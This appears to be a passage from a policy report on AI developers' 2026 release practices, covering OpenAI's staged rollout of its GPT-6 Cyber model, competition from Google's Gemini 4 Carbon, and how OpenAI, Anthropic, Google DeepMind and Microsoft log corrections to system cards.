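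There are signs of both motives. Shao describes cybersecurity as an important way for OpenAI to grow its business sales, and counts GPT-6 Cyber as the company's fourth cyber model of the year. TrustList gives the price as $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, twice what Willison (2026) reported for Astra. But in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Two months after Astra's release, defensive use through Daybreak Blue was still in early testing, which would be slow if OpenAI were interested only in sales.

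Competition probably matters too. TrustList reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, while Google lists 54.8% for Gemini 4 Carbon, which it opened to the public five days after GPT-6 Cyber came out. The companies may have run the test differently, and a high score doesn't mean that the public version will help with attacks. Still, a company will find it harder to justify reserving a model for approved customers when a rival sells one that is about as capable. The timing of GPT-6 Cyber doesn't prove that OpenAI was reacting to Carbon, because Fortune had reported the planned release in September.

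The schedule is a better clue to whether OpenAI was learning from each group. On launch day, before the first group could have produced much evidence, OpenAI said it would extend GPT-6 Cyber to all Daybreak Red customers over the coming weeks. A company can plan a staged release and still stop if something goes wrong, so the announcement alone doesn't show that the first stage was a formality. Outsiders would need to know what would have made OpenAI stop. If it published the number of vetted accounts it had suspended, or delayed a stage because of what it found, they would have good reason to think it was learning.

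### How developers correct their cards

Developers also revise the evidence behind their restrictions. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and had recorded three kinds of correction in its change log by 22 September.

On 9 September, the developer clarified how its alignment tests relate to the model's training, including which tests it had built after training. It also added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings, and removed a plot comparing how models reason about being graded, "to reduce confusion". On 22 September, it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the original runs.

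The first correction matters most here because OpenAI counted Astra's better alignment among the main safety facts of the launch. People who read the card in its first six days saw the results without the full explanation of their limits. OpenAI deserves credit for logging the change, but the log omits the old health scores and the deleted plot, so readers need an earlier copy of the card to judge how much a correction changed. Through 29 September, no log entry recorded a change in who could use Astra's cyber abilities.

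Some revisions happen outside the cards. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed scores in the launch post. According to a disclaimer in the post, the scores are the best that Astra reached at any effort setting. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that the system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran the tests.

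OpenAI also publishes some updates as separate documents. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers October changes to both models, and OpenAI lists another Luna update dated 29 October. Separate documents leave the original text intact, so it is easier to see what the company knew at launch. But someone who opens only Luna's first card could miss both later updates.

The other three companies vary in how well they record changes. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 has a changelog, but Google DeepMind's list of model cards gives only the latest date for each card, so readers can see that a card may have changed but not how. Microsoft dates its consumer Copilot note, but readers had to compare the old Microsoft 365 Copilot note with the card that replaced it to notice that Microsoft had added Anthropic's models.

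Outsiders can fill some of the gaps by saving copies of the cards. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' documents, compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 card from early September and found that only links had changed. A tracker like this can show unlogged edits but not the reasons for them, so a developer's own log would be most useful if each entry gave the old text or figure, the new one, and whether the correction affected any restriction.
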